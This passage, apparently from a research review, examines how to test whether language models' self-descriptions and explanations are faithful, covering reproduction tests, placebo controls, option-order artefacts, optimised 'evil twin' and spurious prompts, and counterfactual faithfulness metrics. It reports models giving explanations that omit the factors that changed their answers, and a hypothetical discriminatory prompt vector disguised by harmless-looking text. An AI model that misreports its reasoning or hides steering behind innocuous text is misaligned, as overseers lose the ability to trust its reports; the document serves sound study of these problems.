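For six pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the ten models, had five rounds to rewrite the description. It could see where the receiver's choices on 90 other questions differed from the author's. In five pairs, no rewrite beat the original on those questions. In the sixth, a rewrite of Grok's description for DeepSeek did better by 0.006, but it scored −0.104 on the 110 test items, compared with +0.065 for the original.

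That +0.065 was the only significant gain among the 20 pairs, and a tester who had run only this pair would have reported a success. DeepSeek was also the receiver in all eight significant gains that Babu and colleagues found when a text conveyed a model's ordinary preferences without listing the test answers, so it may just be easier to influence. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), a related study of prompts that assign a character, found that detailed patterns fitted on one model never predicted another model significantly better than a simple shared scaling did. A reproduction score from a single receiver may therefore reflect that receiver as much as the text.

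### Who wrote the description

Some results seem to show self-access only until the tester matches the information behind the descriptions. Babu and colleagues had models describe another model from a list of its choices on the 90 other questions. The described model scored 0.771 when it read one of these descriptions and 0.904 when it read the one it had written by introspection. This gap makes it look as though the model knew something about itself that an observer could not work out.

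But the two writers had different evidence and different instructions. When the described model wrote from the same list of choices as the observers, without being told that the choices were its own, its description scored 0.781. That differs from the observers' score by about 0.01, well within the margin of error. The list was poor because the models' answers to its 90 questions often changed with the order of the options. With a more stable set of questions, the scores rose to 0.846 for observers and 0.852 for the model itself, and authorship again made no detectable difference.

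### Unrelated prose

Any long text in the system prompt might disturb a model's choices. To measure this, Babu and colleagues gave the models placebo texts on subjects that none of the items mention, such as ocean currents. The table below shows how closely each model's choices matched its ordinary ones, averaged over the ten models.

| What the model read | Match with its own ordinary choices |
| --- | --- |
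| the ordinary prompt again | 0.979 |
| no system prompt | 0.960 |
| 500 words on ocean currents | 0.954 |
| 500 words on everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| its own self-description | 0.918 |

Reading its own description moves a model roughly twice as far from its usual behaviour as reading a page on ocean currents does. In the extreme case, Grok 4.3's score fell to 0.843 under its own description but only to 0.968 under the page on ocean currents.

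It is harder to say how much of this effect comes from the content. Descriptions of 500 words or more had a larger effect than factual prose, and that difference was statistically significant, but their difference from the everyday scenes was borderline. At 100 words, neither difference was significant. Self-descriptions also differ from these placebos in form, because they use the first person and often contain instructions or rules about what to refuse. Another model's self-description is a better placebo because it shares those features, and it disturbed the models almost as much as their own did.

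The placebo also helps explain the negative gains. Unrelated prose moved receivers away from the author by 0.010 on average, so any page of text might have caused more than half of the 0.018 loss.

A stricter control replaces the description with one written by a third model. If a description carries information about the model that wrote it, a receiver should end up closer to that model after reading it than after reading the replacement. The average difference was 0.006, at the edge of what the experiment could detect. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar swap with the reasoning that models write out before answering. Reading Llama's reasoning improved a judge model's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on whose reasoning it was.

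### Texts that ought to work

The null result would mean little if a system prompt could not change these choices at all. Babu and colleagues tested this with a positive control, an answer key that listed the author's majority choice on each of the 110 items. In three groups of three models, the receivers scored 0.960, 0.959 and 0.955 with this key.

The author's own copy did no better with the key than a stranger did, at 0.960 in the first group. Both probably fell short of the retest score because the key records only which option the author picked more often, not how consistently it did so.

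The gains from the key were 0.097, 0.046 and 0.062, although the final scores were almost the same. The group with the smallest gain started with the highest baseline, 0.913, so it had the least room to improve. A tester who compares raw gains across receivers can mistake this lack of room for a weakness in the text.

However, a receiver might be able to look up answers in a list but fail at the harder task of working out what a described character would choose. Babu and colleagues therefore wrote three policies of about 150 words each, none of which mentions a test item. One calls for caution and deference to human oversight, one for autonomy and bold risk-taking, and one for whatever produces the most total welfare. A model followed one of these policies while making its choices, and those choices became the new target. The model also wrote a description of itself with the policy still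 in its prompt. Other models then read either the policy or the description.

The policy text produced a gain of 0.198 and the self-description 0.185. Ordinary self-descriptions produced a gain of −0.010 with the same receivers and items. So these receivers can turn a general description into specific choices, and a model can write a description that lets them do so.

This still doesn't explain why the ordinary descriptions failed. The model that wrote a policy-based description had the policy in front of it and could repeat its wording. The receivers also started further from the target, at about 0.68 compared with 0.86, which left more room for a gain. A profile that came from 150 words can fit into 500, but nobody knows whether a model's ordinary preferences can. Behaviours installed by fine-tuning would be a closer comparison, since the model writing the description would have no text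 to copy.

### An artefact of option order

Babu and colleagues also gave receivers examples of the author model's choices on other questions, to see whether examples worked better than prose. The gain was negative each time, at −0.061 with 30 examples, −0.087 with 60 and −0.060 with 90. Taken at face value, this means that seeing a model's actual choices makes other models choose less like it.

The examples were flawed because every line had the form "Given X vs Y, you chose X", with the chosen option always first. Receivers picked up the pattern, choosing the first option 62.7% of the time after 30 examples, compared with 49.5% under the ordinary prompt. The test presents each item in both orders, so a receiver that always took the first option would pick A exactly half the time. Against an author that always picks A, such a receiver would score 0.69, the same as the coin-tosser.

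The answer key used the same format and still worked, because the receivers could look up each answer and didn't need the pattern. They chose the first option 50.6% of the time. The positive control therefore succeeded without revealing the fault, and the tester had to check the receivers' answers for position bias directly.

With the order randomised, the gain from 30 examples was still −0.043. The examples came from the 90 questions with unstable answers, on which up to a third of the author's choices were ties. When Babu and colleagues randomised the order and also took the examples from stable questions, the gain was −0.008, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.024. Most of the apparent harm was gone, but there was still no benefit. Because each correction changed more than one thing, Babu and colleagues can't say how much of the harm came from the order and how much from the unstable questions.

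Averages can hide the effect of option order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could answer or decline, and each question was asked with the options in three different orders. Using one fixed order changed the overall rate of declining by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between answering and declining depending on position alone. A fidelity score compares responses item by item, so it would count those switches as differences in preference.

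### When a true description fails

None of this shows that the ten models described themselves falsely, because a receiver may be unable to carry out a correct description. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It picked A in all 200 calls, but it gave the right proportions when asked in a single call to describe the distribution.

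Suppose an author picks A 70% of the time and its description correctly reports this. A receiver that responds like GPT-4o will always pick A and score 0.83 on the item, below the average baseline of 0.89. The receiver might have scored better if the description had left this out.

Receivers also have trouble with long lists of priorities. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank 16 values, put each model's ranking into its own system prompt, and measured whether this brought its choices in moral dilemmas closer to the ranking. A few models improved, but many got worse, including all the Claude models they tested. The experiment scored choices against the ranking itself, so the models that got worse were failing to follow it, whether or not it described them accurately. Mahajan and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues had earlier found improvements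 of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

A stronger receiver can succeed with a text that a weaker one fails to use. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a model to summarise people's preferences between pairs of answers as a short list of principles, then checked whether another model could reproduce the preferences from the list. One version reversed every preference, so that the principles went against what models normally favour. These principles raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed preferences from 27% to 66%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. With the original preferences, even GPT-4o showed no real improvement, because it already agreed with most of those preferences without the principles. A tester who used only GPT-3.5-Turbo, or only the original preferences, would have had little reason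 to think the principles were any good.

The text may also be too short or too general to determine the choices. "I value accuracy" may be true of a model without showing whether it would round a figure in a headline. If the receiver values accuracy just as much, the sentence gives it no reason to change. Longer descriptions didn't help in the quine test, which is evidence that shortness isn't the main problem. But the same authors wrote the long and short versions, and they may have left the same things out of both. Babu and colleagues point out that 110 majority choices would in principle fit into a short message, and they don't claim that text can't convey them.

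### When a false description succeeds

Even with all these controls, a high reproduction score can establish that the text moved the receiver towards the target, but not that the text is true.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models another model's written reasoning in place of their own. They used an empty text as the baseline, and they first removed any stated answer from the reasoning so that the models could not copy it. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Some of this was agreement on the same wrong answer, because errors in the reasoning carried over to the models that received it. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the problems right with no reasoning and only 24% right with reasoning from a much smaller model.

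In a similar case from the quine test, Gemma 4 wrote a description, for use by another system, that included an instruction to say it had no preferences. Gemma had given a usable choice about 97% of the time under the ordinary prompt, but a copy with this description in its prompt gave a usable answer in only 163 of 440 calls (37%). The copy obeyed the description even though it was wrong about how Gemma behaves when asked to choose. The description would have passed a test that measured only how often the copy denied having preferences.

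### Forced choices and selected items

The Gemma copy's refusals do not lower its fidelity, because the score uses only answers that contain an A or a B. Babu and colleagues excluded this run because it covered too few items. A model that has no preference or needs more context must pick a letter, give an answer that isn't scored, or answer at random and appear inconsistent.

When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in comparisons of two values, the models did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Leaving out these neutral answers made the models' stated rankings agree better with their forced choices in dilemmas, with the correlation for one large Llama model rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to around zero or below. Whether a description looks accurate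 might therefore depend on which format the tester used. *GYROval* (2026) reviews other comparisons of forced and open formats, which had conflicting results on whether forcing a choice exaggerates or weakens a model's leanings.

The selection of items also limits the result. Babu and colleagues started with 200 questions and tried them on six of the ten models. They kept a question only if at least five of the six gave the same majority answer in both option orders. All 90 rejected questions failed this requirement. It protects the score from position bias, but it restricts the test to preferences that most models hold firmly, and a description might have more effect on weaker preferences. The requirement was also stricter than the rule they had planned, under which 40 of the rejected questions would have been eligible.

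They screened the models in a similar way. Llama 3.1 8B changed 78% of its choices when the options swapped places, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed the check, so neither was used as an author or a receiver. For the six models used in the screening, the same answers helped select the questions and served as the author's profile. If an author's answers to a question were consistent partly by luck, they would be less consistent on a second run, which would lower every later score on that question, whatever the receiver had read.

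All the items are in English and take a single exchange, so even a well-measured failure on them does not show whether a description could reproduce the author's tone, its way of reasoning or its conduct over a long conversation.

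## Text that reproduces a behaviour without describing it

The self-descriptions in the quine test were readable but produced no gain on average. Other texts produce the right behaviour in a receiver, but a person reading them could not tell what the behaviour is. One example is the word "lack", which Hewitt and colleagues came across in an informal trial before their main experiments. They asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six others.

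Gemma had made up the etymology, but asking it for "a lack answer" did shorten its replies, closing 65% of the gap. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the trained embedding. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

### Two readings of "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that consistently produces a behaviour in models but seems unrelated to it to people. If they are right, Gemma answered the question correctly, using "lack" in a sense that Gemini shares but people don't.

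A more ordinary explanation is that almost any odd word in that position makes a model write less. Gemini could then react as Gemma did even if "lack" had no special meaning for either model, and Gemma's choice of the word would be no evidence about the embedding. The word may not be so mysterious to people either, since "a lack answer" sounds like an answer with something missing.

A random-word baseline would help decide between these explanations. The tester would put 50 unrelated words into the same sentence and count how many shorten the replies as much as "lack" does. Hewitt and colleagues report no such baseline in the paper or its appendix. They do report scores for 50 synonyms that Gemma generated for the seven trained words of their main experiment, and some of these can serve as makeshift controls.

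| Target behaviour (ordinary Gemma) | Word in "Give me a … answer" | Average | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one sentence (42.9 sentences) | record | 42.8 | 0% |
| | citation | 37.1 | 14% |
| | text | 17.7 | 60% |
| | lack | 15.8 | 65% |
| | statement | 7.0 | 86% |
| short answers (787.1 words) | accurate | 597.2 | 27% |
| | corresponding | 568.9 | 31% |
| | identical | 380.7 | 58% |
| refusals (rating 1.3) | unit | 1.4 | 1% |
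| | component | 1.5 | 3% |
| | nonfunctional | 4.7 | 44% |

"Record" has no effect, so not every word put in this sentence shortens replies. But "text" closes almost as much of the gap as "lack". The most useful row is "accurate", because the short-answer word started from the embedding of "accurate". Asking for "an accurate answer" therefore shows the effect of that embedding before any training, which is already 27% of the gap. "Corresponding" and "identical" have nothing to do with length and close even more. Many words make Gemma briefer when put in this sentence, so a good part of the 65% may have nothing to do with what the trained word meant.

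Refusals and the overuse of "like" are harder to trigger by accident than brevity, so brevity is an easy target behaviour for a test. For refusals, "unit" and "component" barely change the rating. "Nonfunctional" closes 44% of the gap, but a person could guess that a nonfunctional answer would be unhelpful. None of the five synonyms for the word that makes Gemma overuse "like" closes more than 5% of the gap.

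The synonyms Gemma gave for words that started from "single" also resemble their starting word, as "exact" resembles "accurate". This is an observation from the table, not a claim by Hewitt and colleagues. For the "like" word, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", and for the flattery word it gave "unique", "distinct" and "individual". In one transcript about the single-sentence word, which started from "accurate", Gemma offers an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", though the user had not typed "accurate".

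The starting word can't explain all the synonyms. The long-answer word also started from "accurate", but Gemma's synonyms for it included "lengthy" and "voluminous", which correctly describe long answers. Among the synonyms for the flattery word, "unparalleled" closed 33% of the gap and "individual" only 4%, so training may have moved the embedding from "single" towards praise.

### Irrelevant prompts that work

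*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far irrelevant text can steer a model. The researchers searched for system prompts that produce a behaviour without mentioning it. One model wrote 24 candidates about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The same model then wrote 24 variations on the five best. After three such rounds, the researchers kept the prompt that scored highest on a separate set of questions.

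Some prompts from the search worked better than plain instructions. On one multiple-choice test, Llama-3.2-1B picked the first answer on 35% of questions when told to do so every time, and on 82% when given a prompt from the search. These prompts were perhaps more relevant to the behaviour than they sound. The researchers had the writer use themes of primacy for this target and themes of misdirection for wrong answers, so an attentive reader might have guessed what some of the prompts were for.

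Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of meaningless characters. On a set of hard science questions, these raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B to 55%, about the same as the readable irrelevant prompts (54%) and well above the best standard prompt (41%). The gibberish still included a few English words about formatting the final answer, which may account for some of the gain. Gibberish was much worse at making Qwen choose the first option, succeeding 57% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the readable prompts.

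The search for irrelevant prompts did badly when the behaviour was specific and the model capable. Telling Qwen to answer every maths problem with a prime number worked 66% of the time. The best irrelevant prompt worked 15% of the time, which may just be the share of answers that are prime anyway. A description that gets a capable receiver to produce prime numbers is therefore much better evidence than one that gets it to be brief.

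### Evil twins

A search that doesn't have to produce readable text can match a prompt's effects more closely. To make what they call an evil twin, Melamed and colleagues take an ordinary prompt p\*, collect 100 replies to it, and look for another string p that makes those same replies as probable as possible. They measure the remaining difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where E is the average over replies to p\*:

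d(p\* ‖ p) = E[log P(reply | p\*) − log P(reply | p)]

The search changes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each position, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best.

For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to write a prompt that could have produced them. Two of their examples follow, with the divergence from the original in brackets.

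| Original prompt | GPT-4's reconstruction | Evil twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect (4.4) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means a typical reply to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable under the twin, and a divergence of 16.3 means it is about 12 million times less probable. These factors are for whole replies, so the difference per word is much smaller.

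A reproduction test scored this way would rank the twin above GPT-4's question about stars, even though most people would call that question a fair paraphrase. In 92% of 100 cases, a search that began from GPT-4's reconstruction found a string closer to the original than the reconstruction was. When the search began from arbitrary tokens, the figure was 54%. Penalizing unnatural text made the strings easier to read, but the versions without the penalty were closer to the original in 70% of comparisons.

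The twins also worked on models that had played no part in the search. Melamed and colleagues found 100 of them using Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and had GPT-4 judge whether other models' replies answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of the twins, and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Therefore, "lack" working on Gemini as well as Gemma is weak evidence that it describes anything. Not every effective text transfers, either. With one prompt that Batorski and colleagues found for school maths problems, OLMo-3-7B reached 90% accuracy but Qwen3.5-0.8B reached only 38%. Prompts found for Qwen itself averaged 53%.

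Evil twins seem to be partly interpretable. In the soil example, "két" is Hungarian for "two", a detail that GPT-4's question leaves out. In a later paper, *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 ten-token strings, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that they could replace with many unrelated tokens, while others were keywords that they could replace only with something related, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

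Garbled text can also preserve enough of an instruction's content to train on. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that three models fine-tuned on garbled versions of the LIMA instructions won between 47% and 52% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on the originals. It attributes this to models filtering out the irrelevant tokens and inferring a meaning from the rest. Many evil twins therefore probably contain a description that is too damaged for most people to read.

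However, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that small subsets of a model's activations clearly distinguish optimised prompts from natural language. This is another reason to doubt that the same behaviour comes from the same process. A tester who can read the activations may also be able to use them to spot optimised prompts.

### Prompt waywardness

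Sometimes the text reads perfectly well but has nothing to do with the behaviour. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied prompt vectors, lists of numbers that researchers train to make a frozen model do a task, much as they train the embedding of a new word. A common way to put such a vector into words is to look up the vocabulary item with the nearest embedding. To find out how misleading this can be, they trained vectors to do one task while staying close to a text about something else:

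loss = task loss + γ × distance from the embeddings of the chosen text

The experiments used a γ of 0.01, where γ controls how much the distance matters. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. Across five classification tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% on average, and the vectors lost less than 2% of the accuracy that unconstrained vectors achieved. One set of vectors sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another set rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code.

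Such mismatches are possible because many different vectors share the same nearest vocabulary item. A trained vector can be any of these, and because it enters the model before the first layer, every layer can amplify a small shift. Khashabi and colleagues trained some vectors to stay close to a correct description of the task and others to stay close to irrelevant text. The first group did no better than the second, and both lost about 1.5%.

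A reproduction test should catch this error. The receiver gets the words themselves, whose embeddings differ from the trained vectors, and an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts should not lead it to sort news stories by topic. The tester should also try a correct description of the task. A small, old model such as the GPT-2 used in this study may fail with that too, in which case a low score would not be evidence against the text.

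Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells prompt vectors for ranking résumés. The vectors discriminate against a minority, but the company reassures its customers by showing them the text nearest to the vectors, which looks harmless. A customer could give the model that text as an ordinary prompt and compare the resulting ranking with the one the vectors produce. The discrimination would show up as a difference between the two rankings, but only if some of the résumés came from that minority.

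A more accurate reading of the vectors won't necessarily pass the test. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) copy the model's internal representations of the vectors into a second prompt that lists descriptions of other tasks, and let the model continue the list. For news classification, one result was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which correctly names all four categories. But Ramati et al. note that such texts don't necessarily get the model to output the category labels, so they cannot replace the vectors.

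In another test of the descriptions, Ramati and colleagues trained vectors on a dataset in which certain words are misleadingly associated with certain answers, then asked what features the vectors used. The model's predictions tended to favour the associated answer when the resulting text included one of those words, and showed no bias on average when it didn't. A description can therefore be informative even if it would fail as a replacement.

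### Descriptions that demonstrate the behaviour

A text can also pass on a behaviour by exhibiting it. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about the word that makes it overuse "like", Gemma described its responses as focused on individual elements and broken into small parts. It never mentioned overusing "like", but it wrote sentences such as "I'm more like, a collection of data". Gemini's summary of the transcript specified a solitary, introspective tone and short sentences, which came from the content of Gemma's answers. It also specified frequent fillers such as "like" and "you know?", which seem to come from Gemma's style. The summary closed 32% of the gap.

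Gemini can pick up a behaviour from examples, though not every behaviour equally well. In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues gave models ten examples of each of five behaviours under an invented label, with no description. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model that wrote the summaries, closed 140% of the gap for "like" and 109% for flattery, but only 41% for wrong answers.

The receiver may also imitate a description without a summariser in between. In the same experiment, ten examples took Gemma 71% of the way to single-sentence answers, but only 13% of the way to overusing "like". Suppose a model that always answers in one line describes itself as "warm, patient and thorough". The description is also one line long, and a receiver might copy its length and ignore its content. The description would then pass the reproduction test for brevity even though it is false.

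To separate form from content, the tester can have another model rewrite the description in a plain style and at a different length. As a second control, the tester can give the receiver a passage in the original style about an unrelated subject. If the unrelated passage reproduces the behaviour and the rewritten description does not, the receiver was imitating the style.

### Paraphrases, random words and human readers

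If a text works through its meaning, a paraphrase should work about as well. For "lack", possible paraphrases from Gemma's own list include "absence", "void" and "without", but Hewitt and colleagues report no scores for them. If asking for "an absence answer" produced answers as short as asking for "a lack answer" does, the idea of something missing would probably be responsible. This test can't be applied to "waysierno", because nobody could paraphrase it.

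The tester should apply this check to the behaviour in question and not to the full distribution of replies, because even GPT-4's fair paraphrase of the star prompt diverged a good deal from the original on that measure. Shuffling the words can't replace this check, since Melamed and colleagues found that evil twins were less sensitive to word order than ordinary prompts on the Pythia models but more sensitive on Mistral.

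Random words should match the word under test in part of speech and approximate frequency, and should go into the same sentence. They should include the word that supplied the starting embedding. The number of synonyms tried also matters. Suppose one random word in ten shortens replies as much as "lack" does. If a model has no information about the trained word and generates ten synonyms, the chance that at least one shortens replies that much is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The tester should therefore compare the best of ten synonyms with the best of ten random words, over many such draws.

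The tester can also show the text to people who have not seen the behaviour and ask them what a model would do after reading it. If they chose from the seven behaviours of Hewitt and colleagues, random guesses would be right one time in seven. People shown the long description of wrong answers would probably do badly, because it would lead them to expect random words and misspellings, not false statements.

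The readers have to commit to a prediction before they see any output. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked by eye which tokens in their strings seemed important, and they did fairly well. The tokens they picked had a median of 2 interchangeable substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. But they could see the model's continuation, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the continuation from the string.

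The customer-service model's claim about hurried users would pass all three checks and still be wrong about the conversations the operator asked about. "The user is in a rush" would shorten the fresh copy's answers as effectively as the original wording did, most random phrases presumably would not, and any reader would expect that phrase to produce short answers.

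## Testing the reasons given for a single decision

To find out why the customer-service model kept its original answers short, the tester has to change one of those original conversations. The tester can check whether the stated reason was necessary by removing it, and whether it was sufficient by removing everything else.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put both tests into formulas for rationales, by which they mean snippets of the input that support a prediction. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen answer on the full input x. Let r be the rationale and x∖r the input without it. The scores are

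comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where every probability is for the answer chosen on the full input. Comprehensiveness measures necessity. Both scores are losses of confidence, so a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is negative. One sentence of the review calls the film boring, and another calls the acting terrible. The rationale is the sentence that calls the film boring.

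| Input | Probability of "negative" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| full review | 0.90 | |
| only the rationale | 0.85 | sufficiency 0.05 |
| review without the rationale | 0.88 | comprehensiveness 0.02 |

The rationale is enough for the prediction but not needed, because the complaint about the acting also supports that prediction. A tester would rate the rationale excellent on sufficiency alone but almost irrelevant on comprehensiveness alone. If removing both sentences lowers the probability to 0.30, the pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, although each sentence may score low on its own.

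DeYoung and colleagues used the scores to compare methods that rank the words of an input by importance. They removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They did the same with words ranked at random, since even a useless ranking gets some score.

| Dataset | Ranking of words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
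| | attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| fact-checking | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME estimates each word's importance by running the classifier on many altered copies of the input, while attention weights come from inside the network. On fact-checking, attention had a sufficiency score of 0.122, and random words did equally well. On film reviews, attention matched the words people marked as evidence more closely than LIME did, but LIME did better on both scores.

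### Explanations in sentences

A chatbot seldom explains itself by listing snippets of the input. Its reasons may contain words that the input doesn't, so a tester has to turn them into a change of input before either score applies. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways to do this and tried them on versions of T5-base, a small model that they trained to give both answers and explanations. The rates they found are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but their choices in designing the tests still affect how to interpret a rate.

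The input reconstruction test is a reproduction test for one decision. It builds a new input from the model's stated reasons and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In the e-SNLI dataset, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence described people talking outside a building and the second said they were having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the rebuilt input, "People are talking" followed by "They are having a chat", the model answered that the first sentence implied the second. The stated reason didn't lead to the original answer, so the explanation failed the test.

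This procedure works only on explanations that follow a known template and contain two full sentences. Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI cases, depending on the model. They found unfaithful explanations in 7.7% to 9.7% of all cases, or 17% to 24% of the cases they could rebuild. The lower range in effect counts the remaining cases as passes, although they were never tested.

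The denominator also distorts the comparison with their other dataset, ComVE, in which the model picks the less sensible of two sentences. There they could test every case by replacing the sensible sentence with the explanation, and 23% to 40% of explanations failed. Averaged over the four models, the failure rate on ComVE is 3.7 times that on e-SNLI if all e-SNLI cases count, but only about 1.6 times if the untested ones are left out. Passing the test on ComVE is also weaker evidence, because the nonsensical sentence is still in the input and the model may be able to pick it whatever the explanation says.

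The counterfactual insertion test adds a word that changes the model's prediction, then checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. Atanasova and colleagues gave a model a description of a man in a black suit, followed by "A tall person in a suit", and it answered "neutral". When they inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the answer changed to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person. The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue".

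The inserted words were chosen either at random or by an editor, a model trained to find insertions that change the prediction. The table gives the e-SNLI results for one of the four models.

| Inserted words | Cases where the prediction changed | Explanation omits the word (share of changed cases) | Explanation omits the word (share of all cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random | 38.9% | 60.4% | 23.5% |
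| from the editor | 56.7% | 46.1% | 26.2% |
| either | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |

The model looks less faithful with random words if the tester divides failures by the number of changed predictions, but less faithful with the editor's words if the tester divides by all cases, because the editor changed more predictions and so gave the explanations more chances to fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the random version of this test and reports both rates.

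The number of attempts also affects the failure rate. The random version tried four words in each of four positions, and a case failed if any of the 16 insertions caused an unmentioned change. If each insertion had an independent 3% chance of causing such a change, 39% of cases would fail. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could raise the rate, and they don't present the rate as an estimate of overall unfaithfulness.

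A faithfulness score calculated over all examples can hide a complete failure when few predictions change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a score equal to one minus the share of all examples in which the prediction changes and the explanation omits the intervention that caused the change. If two predictions in 100 change and neither explanation mentions the intervention, the model scores 0.98. The study therefore also reports how often explanations mention the intervention when the prediction changes, which is 0% in this example.

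A high rate of mentions is not enough either, because an explanation that repeats the whole input mentions everything. Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, of which 20 change the answer. The explanations mention 16 of those 20, but also 64 of the 80 that make no difference. The mention rate is 80% in both groups, so a mention doesn't show whether a word changed the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes measuring the correlation, over all insertions, between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, which is zero in this example.

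In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, models with eight billion parameters initially showed almost no correlation between mentioning a randomly inserted word and that word having changed their answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded them for mentioning the word only if it had changed the answer raised the correlation to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. Other copies learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. Their answers became fairly accurate, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but their written explanations often still said that the word had no effect. A tester who finds a factor missing from an explanation should therefore ask about it directly before concluding that the model can't report it.

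Inserting words only tests reasons that the tester has added. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to concepts already in the question. It estimates how much each concept affects the answer, then scores how well those estimates agree with how often each concept is given as an influence in the model's explanations.

### Necessity and sufficiency of named factors

A recent test of commercial models measures necessity and sufficiency separately for each factor in an explanation. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave models two kinds of decision, with 100 synthetic cases of each:

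- Recommending a financial advisor. The model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, net worth and financial goals, and chooses one of 13 advisors.
- Rating the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as profanity, harmful requests and jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

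The model also had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that had most influenced its decision, and rank them. Pawar and colleagues found that when they repeated the question, about nine in ten of the named factors changed if models answered in their own words, and about one in four changed if models chose from the list. A stable answer can still be wrong, but the tester needs one to know which part of the input to change.

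For a factor f, an original input x and the model's original output y, the two scores are

PN(f) = share of trials in which M(x with f changed) ≠ y

PS(f) = share of trials in which M(x with only f kept) = y

where M is the model's output and each score uses three trials. To measure PN in the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues replaced the field with the most different valid value, so that a client in the oldest age band moved to the youngest. In the risk task they deleted the passage. To measure PS, they replaced the other 17 fields with "UNKNOWN", or deleted the other risky passages. The list of advisors and the ordinary request always stayed in place, so PS is sufficiency given that context. It differs from Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which starts from cases where the factor and the behaviour are both absent.

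Spearman's rank correlation then measured how closely the model's order matched the order of the scores. For three factors without ties, the correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 if one order reverses the other. Random orders give an average correlation of zero.

| Model | Advisor, PN | Advisor, PS | Risk, PN | Risk, PS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
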